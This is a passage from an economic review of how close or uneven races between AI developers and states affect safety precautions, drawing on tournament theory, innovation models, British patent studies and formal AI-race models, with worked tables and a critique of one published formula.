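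On this reasoning, the leader should play safe and the laggard should gamble, and a close race should produce less gambling than an uneven one. Kräkel and Sliwka (2004), in *Risk Taking in Asymmetric Tournaments*, show that this need not happen, because the amount of risk also changes how hard the competitors work afterwards. With twice the spread, a small push between equals adds 2 percentage points to the chance of winning instead of 4, so both can work less. When the gap is 2, it adds 1.2 points instead of 0.6, because a lucky laggard can now catch up, and both have to work harder. In the working-paper version, Kräkel and Sliwka (2001), more risk also lowers effort when abilities are similar and raises it when they are different enough.

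A leader with a small lead may accept a gamble that makes it more likely to lose, because the gamble lets it save effort. A laggard far behind may turn down a gamble that would help it, because it would then have to work hard for a prize it would still probably not win. Depending on which effect is larger, both may take high risks or both may take low ones. Kräkel (2008), in *Optimal risk taking in an uneven tournament game with risk averse players*, adds conditions under which a leader can raise its chance of winning by increasing risk, and a laggard by reducing it. This is possible when the two change their efforts by different amounts in response to risk.

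Evenly matched rivals may also take more risk. *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking* (Hvide 2002) lets the competitors in a Lazear-Rosen tournament choose both how hard to work and how much risk to take, and the only equilibrium has too much risk and little effort. When luck decides most of the result, working hard brings little advantage, so two equals who both gamble can work less and still each win half the time. *How noise affects effort in tournaments* (Drugov and Ryvkin 2020) confirms that effort falls as luck becomes more dispersed, although variance alone is not the right measure of dispersion. Hvide's remedy is to give the top prize to whoever has the most moderate output, which restores hard work and low risk. An employer can set such a rule, but nobody is in a position to set one for an AI race.

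In these models, a competitor whose gamble fails only loses the contest, which it might have lost anyway. In an AI race, the bad result may be a disaster that harms everyone, so evenly matched racers with a good chance of winning would have more reason to avoid a bad result than Hvide's workers do. The theory therefore applies better to gambles on speed than to gambles on safety.

### Cheating and the chance of getting caught

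Cheating is probably the closest match in contest theory to skimping on safety. Like effort, it reliably improves performance, but it risks losing the prize, which matters most to a competitor that would otherwise win. *Cheating in contests* (Gilpatric, 2011) models equal contestants who choose how hard to work and how much to cheat at the same time. *Cheating and Enforcement in Asymmetric Rank‐Order Tournaments* (Stowe and Gilpatric, 2010) gives one of two contestants a lead. Both know the size of the lead and decide whether to cheat, and an organiser may audit them. In this model, the leader has more incentive to cheat when audits are unlikely, and the laggard has more when audits are likely.

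An example with made-up numbers shows why the answer changes. Suppose the leader is one unit ahead on the earlier bell curve and cheating is worth one unit. The leader wins 84% of the time if both cheat or neither does, 98% if only the leader cheats, and 50% if only the laggard cheats.

| | Gain from cheating if the rival is honest | Gain from cheating if the rival cheats |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Leader** | 14 points | 34 points |
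| **Laggard** | 34 points | 14 points |

When audits are rare, each competitor expects the other to cheat. The leader then gains more from cheating, because the laggard would otherwise erase its lead. When audits are common, each expects the other to be honest. The laggard then gains more from cheating, and it also loses less if caught because it had only a 16% chance of winning.

Suppose a contestant caught cheating loses the prize to the other. In this example, a laggard facing an honest leader stays honest only if the chance of an audit is at least 68%, while 14% is enough for the leader. If the two were level, each would need 41%. As the gap closes, the leader becomes more tempted to cheat and the laggard less.

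The same arithmetic applies to an AI race if a disaster replaces the audit and enmity is 1, meaning that a disaster is no worse than losing. To gain the same speed against a fully careful rival, the laggard would accept a 68% chance that its AI causes a disaster, an evenly matched racer 41%, and the leader 14%. Because the laggard is the least careful, whether an uneven race is safer overall depends on how often the laggard wins. The comparison with cheating is limited because a cheater who is caught loses the prize to an honest rival, which gives the rival a reason to stay honest, whereas an AI disaster leaves nothing for a careful rival to win.

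*Deterrence in Rank-Order Tournaments* uses a related model to show that the return to cheating depends on whether others cheat, so the same contest can have several equilibria. This result matters especially for close rivals. Giving the first prize to the best performer who did not cheat makes the multiple equilibria less of a problem.

Stowe and Gilpatric also looked for the cheapest way to prevent cheating in a contest. For the same money, auditing either both contestants at once or neither deters more cheating than auditing each separately at random. The organiser can save money by auditing the leader less often than the laggard, and still prevent all cheating.

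## Neck-and-neck firms and discouraged laggards in innovation

A lottery or a contest for a promotion ends when somebody wins, but companies that develop technology usually go on competing, and this year's leader may be level with its rival next year. In economists' models of this longer rivalry, too, firms tend to try hardest when they are level. But these models describe how fast firms innovate, and applying them to safety requires a further argument.

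### Innovating one step at a time

Aghion, Harris and colleagues (2000), in *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation*, modelled an economy in which every industry has two firms. Each innovation lowers a firm's production costs and takes it one step forward. Spending more on research makes the next step likely to come sooner but doesn't guarantee it. A firm that is behind has to catch up before it can take the lead, and it can sometimes catch up for free by copying.

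Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, simplified this by limiting the lead to one step. If a leader innovates again, its rival automatically learns the leader's previous technology and stays one step behind. The leader therefore gains nothing from further research and does none. An industry always has either two level firms or a leader and a laggard.

Competition in this model means how hard level firms compete on price. At one extreme, they collude and split the profit a leader would make. At the other, they undercut each other until neither makes any profit. The leader's profit is the same in both cases.

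A firm decides how much research to do by comparing its profit before and after an innovation. Fiercer price competition lowers the profits of neck-and-neck firms, so they do more research to get ahead of each other, which is called the escape-competition effect. A laggard does less research, because catching up now earns it less. This is a form of the discouragement effect, though in one-off contests a laggard gives up for a different reason, which is that it is unlikely to win. Aghion and his co-authors call the laggard's response to competition the Schumpeterian effect, after the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who thought that large firms produced more progress than perfect competition.

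### An example

Let L be the leader's profit, E the profit of each level firm, and h the rate at which a laggard catches up by copying. If firms care as much about future profits as about present ones, the 2005 model gives

level firm's innovation rate = √(h² + 2(L − E)) − h

laggard's innovation rate = √(h² + (level firm's rate)² + 2L) − h − (level firm's rate).

A rate of 0.5 means one success every two periods on average. In the table, L is 0.5 and h is 0.3 throughout, and only the strength of price competition between level firms varies.

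| | Collusion | Some competition | Full competition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Profit of each level firm | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Level firm's innovation rate | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Laggard's innovation rate | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Average wait until one firm pulls ahead | 1.07 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Average wait until the laggard draws level | 1.48 | 1.68 | 1.86 |
| Average time per step forward | 2.55 | 2.49 | 2.53 |

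The industry's best technology improves only when one of two level firms pulls ahead. The other firm must then catch up before the next improvement, so the time per step forward is the sum of the two waits. More competition shortens the first wait but lengthens the second. The total is shortest in the middle column, so innovation is fastest at a medium level of competition. Plotted against competition, innovation forms the inverted U for which the 2005 paper is known.

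The U is very shallow in this example, with innovation only about 2% faster in the fastest column than in the slowest. Other values of L and h can make it steeper, but the difference is always under 10% in this version of the model. Some values give no U at all. When L is 0.5, more competition always slows innovation if the copying rate is below about 0.14, because industries spend most of their time waiting for a laggard to catch up, and always speeds it up if the copying rate is above about 0.47.

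The inverted U is about price competition, so it does not mean that races with a medium capability gap are the fastest. In the model, level firms do more research than laggards in every column, and leaders do none.

The leader does no research because the model limits its lead to one step. When Aghion and colleagues allowed leads of any size, leaders kept innovating, but did less research than level firms. If each innovation is very small, leaders and level firms spend about the same on research, but the best technology advances twice as fast in a level industry because two firms are advancing it instead of one. With unlimited leads, more price competition nearly always speeds up growth, slowing it only when innovations are very large and copying is not too easy.

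### British patents, 1973 to 1994

Aghion and colleagues tested the 2005 model on 311 companies listed on the London Stock Exchange, grouped into 17 industries. They measured innovation by the average number of patents per company, weighting each patent by how often later patents cited it. They measured competition as 1 minus the industry's average profit margin after the cost of capital, so an industry that makes no profit beyond that cost scores 1. Scores ranged from 0.87 to 0.99 and averaged 0.95. To avoid comparing industries that patent a lot with those that hardly patent, they looked at changes within each industry over time, and they removed changes that affected every industry in a given year.

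If c is the competition score, their main estimate is

log of expected patents = 387.46c − 204.55c² + industry and year effects.

The curve peaks at a score of about 0.947, close to the middle of the data. An industry with a score of 0.90 or 0.99 would have about a third fewer patents than at the peak. This drop is much larger than the model can produce, so the model may explain the curve's shape but not its height.

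Innovation can also affect competition, since a successful innovator may end up with higher profits. They therefore used changes in competition that came from government policy: the privatisations under Margaret Thatcher, the European single market, and rulings by Britain's Monopolies and Mergers Commission. The estimate hardly changed.

They also measured how level each industry was by the average productivity gap between its companies and the most productive one. Industries with below-median gaps had more patents at every level of competition and a steeper inverted U. This is the finding most relevant to close races, and it fits the escape-competition effect. It is weaker evidence than the main estimate because the policy changes provided a test of the effect of competition, but not of the gap. Patents and the productivity gap could easily influence each other, or both could depend on something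 else about the industry.

### Later studies that disagree

Hashmi (2011), in *Competition and Innovation*, a working paper that reuses the 2005 title, repeated the test on 7,789 American manufacturing companies and found that innovation simply rose with competition. To reconcile this with the British result, Hashmi modified the model and assumed that American industries were more level than British ones. The support for this was not strong, since the average productivity gap was 0.49 in both countries. Hashmi (2013), in *Competition and Innovation*, the published version, used exchange rates to isolate the effect of competition and found a mildly negative relationship. Hashmi explained the difference from the British result by assuming the opposite, that British industries were more level, and reported that the data supported this.

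The model is difficult to refute with data of this kind because it can fit either sign, depending on which country has the more level industries. Hashmi also acknowledged that the data and samples might explain the difference. In the working paper, profit margins average about 24% in the American industries and 5% in the British ones, so the two measures of competition are probably not quite the same.

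The British result also depends on the method of analysis. *Innovation and competition* uses the same data, which count the British companies' American patents, but allows the relationship to change in the early 1980s, after the United States set up a new federal appeals court that hears patent cases. Innovation rises with competition up to 1982, and after that there is no relationship. Gelman (2025), in *Reconsidering of "Competition and Innovation"*, fitted a different kind of curve to the data and still found an inverted U, with a probability of over 99%. That finding depended on his assumption, also made in the original analysis, that the curve has the same shape in every industry. He also doubted whether patents and profit margins are good measures of innovation and competition.

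The inverted U is therefore weak evidence for any claim about AI developers. The escape-competition effect among neck-and-neck firms does not depend on the inverted U, and Aghion and other colleagues tested that effect directly in a 2018 laboratory experiment.

### When a small lead ends the race

Some older models treat research as a race for a single prize, such as a patent. Fudenberg, Gilbert, Stiglitz and Tirole showed in 1983 that a firm with a very small head start can sometimes drive its rival out of the race, which economists call preemption.

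Suppose a patent is worth 10. A firm can take one step a month at a cost of 1, or rush and take two steps a month at a cost of 4. Firm A needs four more steps and firm B needs five. If B rushes, it finishes in three months. But A can rush too, finish in two months at a cost of 8, and still make a profit. B can see this, so it knows that any money it spends will be wasted, and it drops out even though it trails by only one step, the smallest possible gap. A then carries on at the cheaper pace, as if it had never had a rival.

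This works only if A notices immediately when B starts to rush. If A finds out a month late, it will have taken one step while B has taken two, and they will be level with three steps to go. A one-step lead is therefore not safe, although B still has to decide whether rushing is worthwhile. With a two-step lead, A would still be ahead when it noticed and could match B from then on. So the lead needed to end the race is roughly the distance a laggard can make up before the leader notices.

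Laggards also have a reason to keep trying if a lucky discovery might let them catch up. Harris and Vickers found in 1985 that when progress is certain, one competitor often gives up at once. When they made progress depend partly on chance in 1987, the follower kept trying, though less hard than the leader, and both tried harder as the gap closed. A third way to leapfrog is to find a new method that makes the leader's experience useless, which is probably more common in a young field.

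AI developers finish models well before releasing them, which hides some of their progress. Fudenberg and Koh found that a longer delay lets a firm build a bigger lead before its rival can respond, which makes breaking away from a slow pace more tempting.

Preemption also depends on a single prize. A laggard that cannot win a patent has no reason to continue, but one in an industry with continuing profits may still have a reason to. In the table, the laggard keeps innovating even under full competition, when catching up earns it nothing, because it has to catch up before it can lead. AI companies sell one model after another, so they look more like the firms in the table. A state that believes the first powerful AI will decide the whole contest is closer to the patent race. Even then, a laggard may take more risks instead of giving up, as players did in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development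 in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*.

### Why a field stays level

Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random before anyone makes a choice, whereas in the step-by-step models the firms' own choices produce the gap between them. Level firms that try hard to get ahead of each other do not stay level for long, and laggards with little to gain take a long time to catch up. In the table, firms are level 42% of the time when they collude and only 27% of the time under full competition. In the British data, productivity gaps were also larger in more competitive industries.

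Copying has the opposite effect. The next table keeps L at 0.5 and price competition at its maximum, and varies only the copying rate.

| Copying rate | Share of time the firms are level | Level firm's innovation rate | Average time per step forward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 17% | 1.00 | 2.9 |
| 1 | 56% | 0.41 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 90% | 0.16 | 3.4 |

With a copying rate of 3, the field is nearly always level and the firms hardly try, because any lead would disappear almost immediately. With no copying, the firms are rarely level but try very hard when they are. Aghion and colleagues found the same pattern in their general model, where a little copying usually speeds up growth because it keeps bringing firms back to level, while a lot slows it down.

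Two AI developers may be close because both are racing hard or because neither can keep a lead for long, so their closeness is weak evidence of how hard they are racing. A policy that protects leads can also make leading more attractive. When Aghion and colleagues assumed that catching up gets harder the further behind a firm is, leaders and level firms in their model did more research, partly to put themselves out of reach. They also considered leaders that could keep an innovation off the market so that followers could not learn from it. Some leaders did this, but never one whose latest innovation put it only one step ahead.

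### From speed to safety

Firms in these models choose how much research to do, but the models don't include safety precautions that firms could skip. A firm that wants to go faster spends more, and it could spend more on safety as well. Faster work makes AI less safe only if other conditions also hold.

Capability research and safety research need the same scarce resources. If a developer has a fixed number of chips and uses a fifth of them for safety work, a closer race makes the chips used for capability research more valuable and gives the developer a reason to move chips out of safety work. The same applies to the few researchers who could do either job. The pressure is weaker if the developer can buy more chips or hire more people at the going price, though it could still have spent its safety money on getting ahead.

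The other is that safety takes time. Some problems only show up after months of use, and governments take years to write rules, however much money a developer has. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety therefore advances at a fixed speed whatever the firms do. The risk depends on how far the most capable system is ahead of safety, so a laggard that is only catching up adds no risk.

If safety work takes three periods to deal with each step forward, it falls behind in every column of the first table, because steps come about every two and a half periods regardless of price competition. In the second table, it keeps up only when the copying rate is 3, where the firms are neck and neck nine tenths of the time.

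For the same reason, the discouragement effect is less reassuring than it sounds. A discouraged laggard does less research, but these models give no reason to think it does that research more carefully.

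## What rivals know and how much luck decides

In the 2013 model of Armstrong and colleagues, the best performer always wins, so a developer that is slightly behind can guarantee a win by cutting safety slightly further. Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024) keep the two-rival version of that model but let the weaker side win by luck. Luck makes a close race less dangerous, and in some cases it makes a level race the safest. They also conclude that rivals are usually safer when they can see each other's capabilities, but that conclusion depends on a formula that appears to be wrong.

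### How luck enters the race

As in the 2013 model, each side draws a capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level, and its performance is capability minus safety. If the two performances are k1 and k2, the chance that the first side wins is

p = exp(m × k1) / (exp(m × k1) + exp(m × k2)).

Economists call this a logistic contest success function, and m is the decisiveness of the race. When m is 0, chance alone decides the winner. As m grows, a racer with a small lead in performance becomes more likely to win. In the limit, the leader always wins, as in the 2013 model.

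If two developers are equally capable but one takes full precautions and the other takes none, the careless one wins 73% of the time when m is 1, 88% when m is 2 and 99% when m is 5.

Cutting safety by a small amount raises a developer's chance of winning at the rate m × p × (1 − p). The table gives this rate for two values of m.

| Lead in performance | m = 1 | m = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
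| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.0002 |

A rate of 1.25 means that giving up 0.01 of safety adds about 1.25 percentage points to the chance of winning. When m is 5, the reward for cutting safety is large when the racers are tied and almost disappears once one is well ahead. When m is 1, the reward is modest whatever the gap and changes slowly as the gap grows, so the closeness of the race matters much less.

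Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one, and low when researchers have to search through many ideas to find one that works. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), an earlier draft of the same work, applied this to AI. A lead should be decisive if powerful AI comes from running known algorithms on more computing power, but if it needs a new idea, a laggard might find it first.

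### How careful equal rivals are

Suppose two rivals know that they are exactly level and both choose the safety level s. If one of them cuts its safety by a small amount d, its chance of winning rises by d × m/4. As in the 2013 model, each extra win is worth s × e to it, where e is enmity, and the price is extra risk of d in the races that it would have won anyway, which here are half of them. The gain equals the cost when

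s × e × m/4 = 1/2, which gives s = 2/(m × e), or full safety if that is more than 1.

The paper proves that the public-information race has exactly one equilibrium in which neither side randomizes, but gives no general formula for it. When the gap is zero, the equilibrium conditions in the appendix of the 2022 draft reduce to 2/(m × e). This goes to 0 as m grows without limit, matching the 2013 answer for a tie.

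With enmity at 1, equal rivals take full precautions as long as m is 2 or less. When m is 5, their safety level is 0.4, so the race has a 60% chance of ending in disaster. Safety rises in inverse proportion to enmity until precautions are complete. At m = 5, halving enmity to 0.5 doubles safety to 0.8, and rivals take full precautions when enmity is 0.4 or less.

The threshold means that two bitter enemies that are exactly level will both be fully careful if a side that dropped every precaution would still lose at least 12 races in 100 to a careful rival. In the 2013 model, the same two enemies would take no precautions.

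### What a gap does when luck matters

When the rivals are not level and enmity is 1, the equilibrium conditions become

leader's safety = 1/(m × laggard's chance of winning)

laggard's safety = 1/(m × leader's chance of winning),

each with a ceiling of 1. As the gap widens, the leader's safety rises because it has more wins to protect. The laggard's falls, but never below 1/m.

The next table gives the disaster risk that follows from these conditions when both sides know the gap.

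| Capability gap | m = 2 | m = 5 | No luck (2013 model) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 2% | 59% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 47% | 50% |
| 1 | 8% | 17% | 0% |
| 2 | 2% | under 1% | 0% |

At m = 5, close races are still the most dangerous, but the danger falls more gradually as the gap widens. Widening the gap from 0 to 0.1 cuts risk by ten points in the 2013 model but by only one point here. Luck also adds a risk to uneven races. With a gap of 1, the leader's safety is 0.98, but the laggard, whose safety is only 0.25, wins one race in five.

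At m = 2, a gap between racers makes the race riskier, contrary to the usual claim. Equally matched racers are perfectly safe, but when there is a gap, the laggard skimps on safety while the leader stays careful. With a gap of 1, the laggard has a safety level of 0.64 and wins 22% of the time, so the risk is 8%. The risk falls again only when the laggard is so far behind that it hardly ever wins. If m is 1 or less, even the laggard is fully careful, so the gap makes no difference.

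Most of the argument about close races therefore depends on decisiveness, which nobody has measured and which Emery-Xu and colleagues admit is hard to quantify. In the model, it combines how much the outcome depends on luck with how much speed a developer gains by giving up its precautions. If full precautions reduce capability only slightly, a given amount of luck does more to discourage skimping on safety.

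Across all the gaps that might occur, risk in the model mostly rises with decisiveness. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove this for no information and private information. For public information, they prove only that risk is higher in the most decisive races than in the least decisive. In their simulations of that case, risk rises steeply and then dips slightly once decisiveness (m) passes 20. Judging from the table, it may dip because a very decisive race gives laggards no chance of winning, even if they are careless.

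### The paper's case for letting rivals see each other

If developers do not know even their own capability, they all choose the same safety level:

s = µ/(2e × [F(µ) − F(0)]), or full safety if that is more than 1.

Here F describes capability after luck is added, so F(µ) − F(0) is the chance that a capability stays between 0 and µ. Without luck that chance is 1, and the formula reduces to the 2013 one for two teams. With µ and enmity both at 1, safety is 0.5 in the 2013 model, 0.69 when m is 5, and complete when m is 2. This case is the safest at every level of decisiveness that Emery-Xu and colleagues examine, as it was in 2013. They consider it unrealistic because states are likely to know something about how to build a new technology.

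With private information, a developer's safety depends on its own capability, x. The published formula is

s(x) = (the area under F^e to the left of x) / F(x)^e, again with a ceiling of 1.

As in 2013, more capable developers are more careful.

Once rivals know each other's capabilities, those that are far apart compete less, while those that are close cut their precautions to get ahead. With µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is riskier than private information when m is above 6 and safer when m is below 6. They explain that as luck grows, laggards win more often, which adds risk, but cutting precautions also brings less benefit, which reduces it. Rivals respond to the smaller benefit by becoming more careful, and they do so quickly when information is public but slowly when it is private, because without public information a developer never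 finds out that its rival is too far behind to win.

This seems to overturn the 2013 finding that public information is riskier when enmity and µ are high. The 2022 draft attributes the disagreement to the 2013 model's extreme assumption that the slightest lead in performance guarantees a win. On this account, publishing capabilities is dangerous only in a decisive race, and otherwise it calms the laggards. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that rules on disclosing capabilities, as distinct from methods, matter for new technologies.

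### A problem with the private-information formula

If µ is close to zero, the two sides always have practically the same capability. Information about capability then makes no difference, so the formulas for all three cases should agree. But with m at 5 and enmity at 1, the formulas for no information and public information both give a safety level of 0.4, while the formula for private information gives 0.28. At least one of the formulas must be wrong.

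The likely cause is a step in the proof in the 2022 draft, which has the same formula for two rivals. The proof adds luck to the rival's capability and then has the rival choose its safety as if it knew the total, but in the game the paper describes, luck comes into play only after both sides have chosen. Since stronger rivals are more careful, a lucky rival in the proof uses part of its luck for extra safety, and an unlucky one makes up for its bad luck by taking fewer precautions. This weakens the influence of luck, so the race becomes more decisive than m indicates.

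The error makes private information look more dangerous than it is. The table gives the winner's expected safety level with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9. The first two columns of results come from the 2022 draft. The draft states an enmity of 0.2 for them, but the public-information figures match the equilibrium conditions only at 0.9. The last column gives approximate figures for the game when luck comes after the choices.

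| Decisiveness (m) | Public information | Private information, published formula | Private information, solved directly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| 7 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| No luck (2013 model) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Under the published formula, public information is safer than private information at m = 4 and riskier at m = 7. When the model is solved directly, private information is safer at both values, and luck makes its advantage larger than in the 2013 model, where the two cases are equally safe at these settings. One reason is that a laggard that can see a strong leader cuts its own safety, and the leader then gives up some of the extra caution its strength would have allowed. With private information, the laggard cannot see the leader's strength and so cannot react to it.

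This does not show that hiding capabilities is always safer. In the 2013 model, public information was safer when µ and enmity were both low, and the same may be true in some cases where luck plays a part. When luck matters enough, the race is fully safe whatever rivals know. The corrected formula gives little support to the claim that luck turns openness about capabilities from a danger into a benefit. The correction does not affect the results for rivals who know the gap, because those results do not use the private-information formula.

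### When the loser's carelessness counts

The 2013 model assumes that only the winner's precautions matter. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax this by making overall safety a weighted average of the two sides' levels. The winner's weight is w, which is somewhere between a half and 1, and the loser has the rest. With equal rivals, or rivals who know nobody's capability, this multiplies the safety level by

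w + (1 − w)(1 − e),

before the ceiling is applied. With enmity at 1 and m at 5, equal rivals choose a safety level of 0.4 when only the winner matters and 0.2 when both matter equally.

Safety falls because each side gets less of the benefit of its own precautions. If it wins, its rival's carelessness can still cause a disaster, and if it loses, its own care mainly protects a success it does not value. The paper compares this with air pollution, where countries have cut sulphur emissions much more than nitrogen oxides because more of the benefit of cutting sulphur stays within the country. An uneven race also becomes more dangerous because the loser is usually the laggard, and laggards tend to take fewer precautions.

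How much the loser's safety matters depends on how AI develops. The 2022 draft suggests that if one developer suddenly discovers the crucial algorithm and the others can copy a safe version of it, the winner's choice is nearly all that matters. If progress is gradual, the loser's system will be almost as powerful as the winner's when the race ends, so its safety will matter almost as much. A long lead is then less reassuring than in the 2013 model, because overall safety depends only partly on how careful the leader is.

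In the journal article, "safety sharing" refers to how the two sides' precautions combine. Neither side in the model shares safety research with the other. Sharing it might let each side take the same precautions while slowing down less, which is a different effect and probably a helpful one.

### Enmity and types of government

Greater enmity makes rivals less careful in all three information cases, and it matters more when the race is decisive. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that enmity can be high either because two states are already hostile or because the technology would greatly strengthen whichever state gets it. They think two bitter rivals would cut few corners to build a slightly better tank, since losing that race would do them little harm.

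They also let states differ in how bad they consider a disaster. Drawing on research that democracies take more care to avoid casualties in war, they assume that democracies fear a disaster more than autocracies do. Average safety then rises with the average cost of a disaster. A democracy is less careful when facing an autocracy than when facing another democracy, because it responds to the autocracy's skimping on safety. However, the evidence that democracies and autocracies differ in this way comes from ordinary wars, where the government that takes a risk does not share the harm equally with its enemy.

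### Uncertainty that the model leaves out

Both sides in the model know how decisive the race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest dropping this assumption, because a state that believes its rival expects a decisive race might cut corners even if it thinks luck matters a great deal. For the same reason, they warn that unfounded hype about fast and certain progress could increase the risk. In an August 2023 manuscript, they also named two restrictive assumptions about safety work: that every unit of it reduces performance by the same amount, and that states know what it achieves. A cautious state that doubted whether its safety research worked would do less of it, which would make the race more dangerous.

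The race also happens only once, so neither side can respond to the other's progress along the way.

### Historical races

Emery-Xu and colleagues use past weapons and space races to illustrate their results. The American missile programme of the 1950s fits the prediction that a state will rush if it believes it is weak and cannot check whether it is. In 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev said that his factories were making missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately expected hundreds of Soviet missiles by 1959. The United States built quickly, and in 1961 it learned that it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. But the number of missiles a state built is weak evidence of how carefully it built them. The United States was also deceived about its rival, whereas the states in the model know the true range of possible capabilities.

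The Soviet launch of the Sputnik satellite in October 1957 is an example of a race in which the rivals knew they were close. It led President Eisenhower to speed up an American satellite programme to which he had given low priority, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. Here too, a visible, close rival made a government hurry, but the example does not show whether its precautions changed.

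The atomic bomb is their test of decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing their results. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk enough for the American government to forecast when it would have a bomb. It then spent heavily on the project, and in 1945 it went ahead with the first test although some physicists still worried that it could ignite the atmosphere. The sequence fits the model, but the United States had also entered the war in December 1941. Greater enmity would have pushed it in the same direction, so we cannot separate the two causes in this case.

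## When the laggard cuts more corners than a close rival

In the models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Emery-Xu and colleagues, each side chooses its precautions once. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a working paper about states competing for military uses of AI, Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe also let a state delay using a new technology until it understands it better. They found that an uneven race can be more dangerous than a close one. Their November 2022 draft is marked preliminary. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, lists the paper under a newer subtitle, with the same abstract apart from spelling.

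### Waiting or deploying

Each of two states has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3. In every period, each has the same fixed chance of rising one level, so a laggard can catch up by luck. Both states see both levels. Each then waits, deploys the strongest version of the technology it can build, or deploys a weaker version it understands better. A stronger version is more likely to win the race and more likely to cause a disaster. A state that reaches level 3 has mastered the technology and can win without risk.

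The choice of version can involve procedures as well as hardware. President Eisenhower authorized American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded, so that they could respond even if they lost contact with him. He knew this made an unintended nuclear war more likely.

An attempt to deploy can win the race, cause a disaster, or do neither, in which case the race continues. When both states try to deploy in the same period, the one with the stronger version goes first, and the other goes only if the first attempt does neither. If the versions are equally strong, a coin toss decides the order.

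Winning is worth 0, losing is worth −e, where e is enmity, and a disaster is worth −1 to both states. Each payoff is 1 lower than in the 2013 model, but here enmity must be below 1, so a disaster is always worse than losing.

The other parameters, with the values that Stafford, Trager and Dafoe use to chart their main result, are:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| α | Chance of rising one knowledge level in a period | 1% |
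| δ0 | Chance of disaster when a state deploys its strongest version | 11% |
| δ1 | Chance of disaster when it deploys a version one level weaker | 1% |
| 1 − σ2 | Chance that a level-2 version ends the race, by winning or by disaster | 25% |
| 1 − σ1 | The same chance for a level-1 version | varies |

They call 1 − σ1 low-tech performance. It measures how capable a laggard is, since a state at level 1 can build nothing better. If it is 14%, a leader at level 2 and a laggard at level 1 have these options, besides waiting:

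| Attempt | Wins | Causes a disaster | Comes to nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leader, strongest version | 14% | 11% | 75% |
| Leader, weaker version | 13% | 1% | 86% |
| Laggard, only version | 3% | 11% | 86% |

The laggard's only version is as powerful as the leader's weaker version but eleven times as likely to cause a disaster, because the laggard understands it less well. If the laggard reaches level 2, it can deploy an equally powerful version with a 1% risk of disaster.

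### When the laggard waits and when it gambles

The result depends mainly on enmity multiplied by low-tech performance, e(1 − σ1):

- If it is at most 2δ1, nobody deploys before mastering the technology, so there is no risk.
- If it is above 2δ1 but no higher than a threshold τ, the laggard waits, and the race is riskier when the two states are level.
- If it is above τ, the laggard gambles, and the race is riskier when there is a gap.

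Stafford, Trager and Dafoe prove this for cases where δ1 is low, δ0 is intermediate and learning is either slow enough or fast enough. Their numerical calculations suggest that the general pattern holds much more widely.

If two level states both wait, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of −e/2. Trying the weaker version once ends the race with probability 1 − σ1. Compared with waiting, this adds (1 − σ1)e/2 to a state's expected payoff and subtracts δ1, so neither state takes the risk when e(1 − σ1) is at most 2δ1.

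The condition for gambling is similar. If the laggard is sure to lose by waiting, it gains e(1 − σ1) and loses δ0 by making an attempt, so it gambles when the gain is larger. That is, enmity must be higher than the share of its successful or disastrous attempts that would be disasters. With low-tech performance at 14%, that share is 11 in 14, or 79%. The exact threshold is close to this, at an enmity of 0.79 and a τ of 0.11.

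The next table shows the game's solution at the chart's values. In the gap case, one state is at level 2 and the other at level 1, while in the level race both are at level 2.

| Enmity | Low-tech performance | What the laggard does | Disaster risk with a gap | Disaster risk when level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 14% | Waits | 0% | 0% |
| 0.15 | 14% | Waits | 3.4% | 6.8% |
| 0.5 | 14% | Waits | 6.7% | 6.8% |
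| 0.9 | 11.5% | Waits | 8.1% | 8.1% |
| 0.9 | 14% | Gambles | 41% | 6.8% |

At an enmity of 0.15, both states wait while there is a gap and take the 1% risk of the weaker version only if they become level, so a level race is twice as risky as one that starts with a gap. At an enmity of 0.5, the laggard still waits, but the leader deploys its weaker version immediately and usually finishes before the laggard learns anything. The level race is still riskier, but only by a few hundredths of a percentage point.

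Even a laggard that is bitterly hostile to its rival waits if its technology is poor enough. At a low-tech performance of 11.5%, an attempt has a 0.5% chance of winning and an 11% chance of causing a disaster. That risk isn't worth taking even at an enmity of 0.9, so the laggard in effect gives up unless it catches up.

When low-tech performance rises to 14%, the laggard decides to take the risk. It expects to lose, and at an enmity of 0.9 losing is nearly as bad as a disaster. Compared with certain defeat, a 3% chance of winning adds 0.027 to its expected payoff, while an 11% chance of disaster subtracts only 0.011. The laggard tries again every period and eventually wins about 11% of the races, while its own attempts cause a disaster in 37%. Participants in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* also took more risks when they were behind, and laggards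 in tournament theory gamble for a similar reason.

When the two enemies are level, each has an even chance of winning with a version that carries a 1% risk, so neither has a reason to use the dangerous one. Stafford and his co-authors compare this with runners near the end of a race. Those who are neck and neck avoid cheating if they might be caught, those far behind give up, and those slightly behind can win only by cutting corners.

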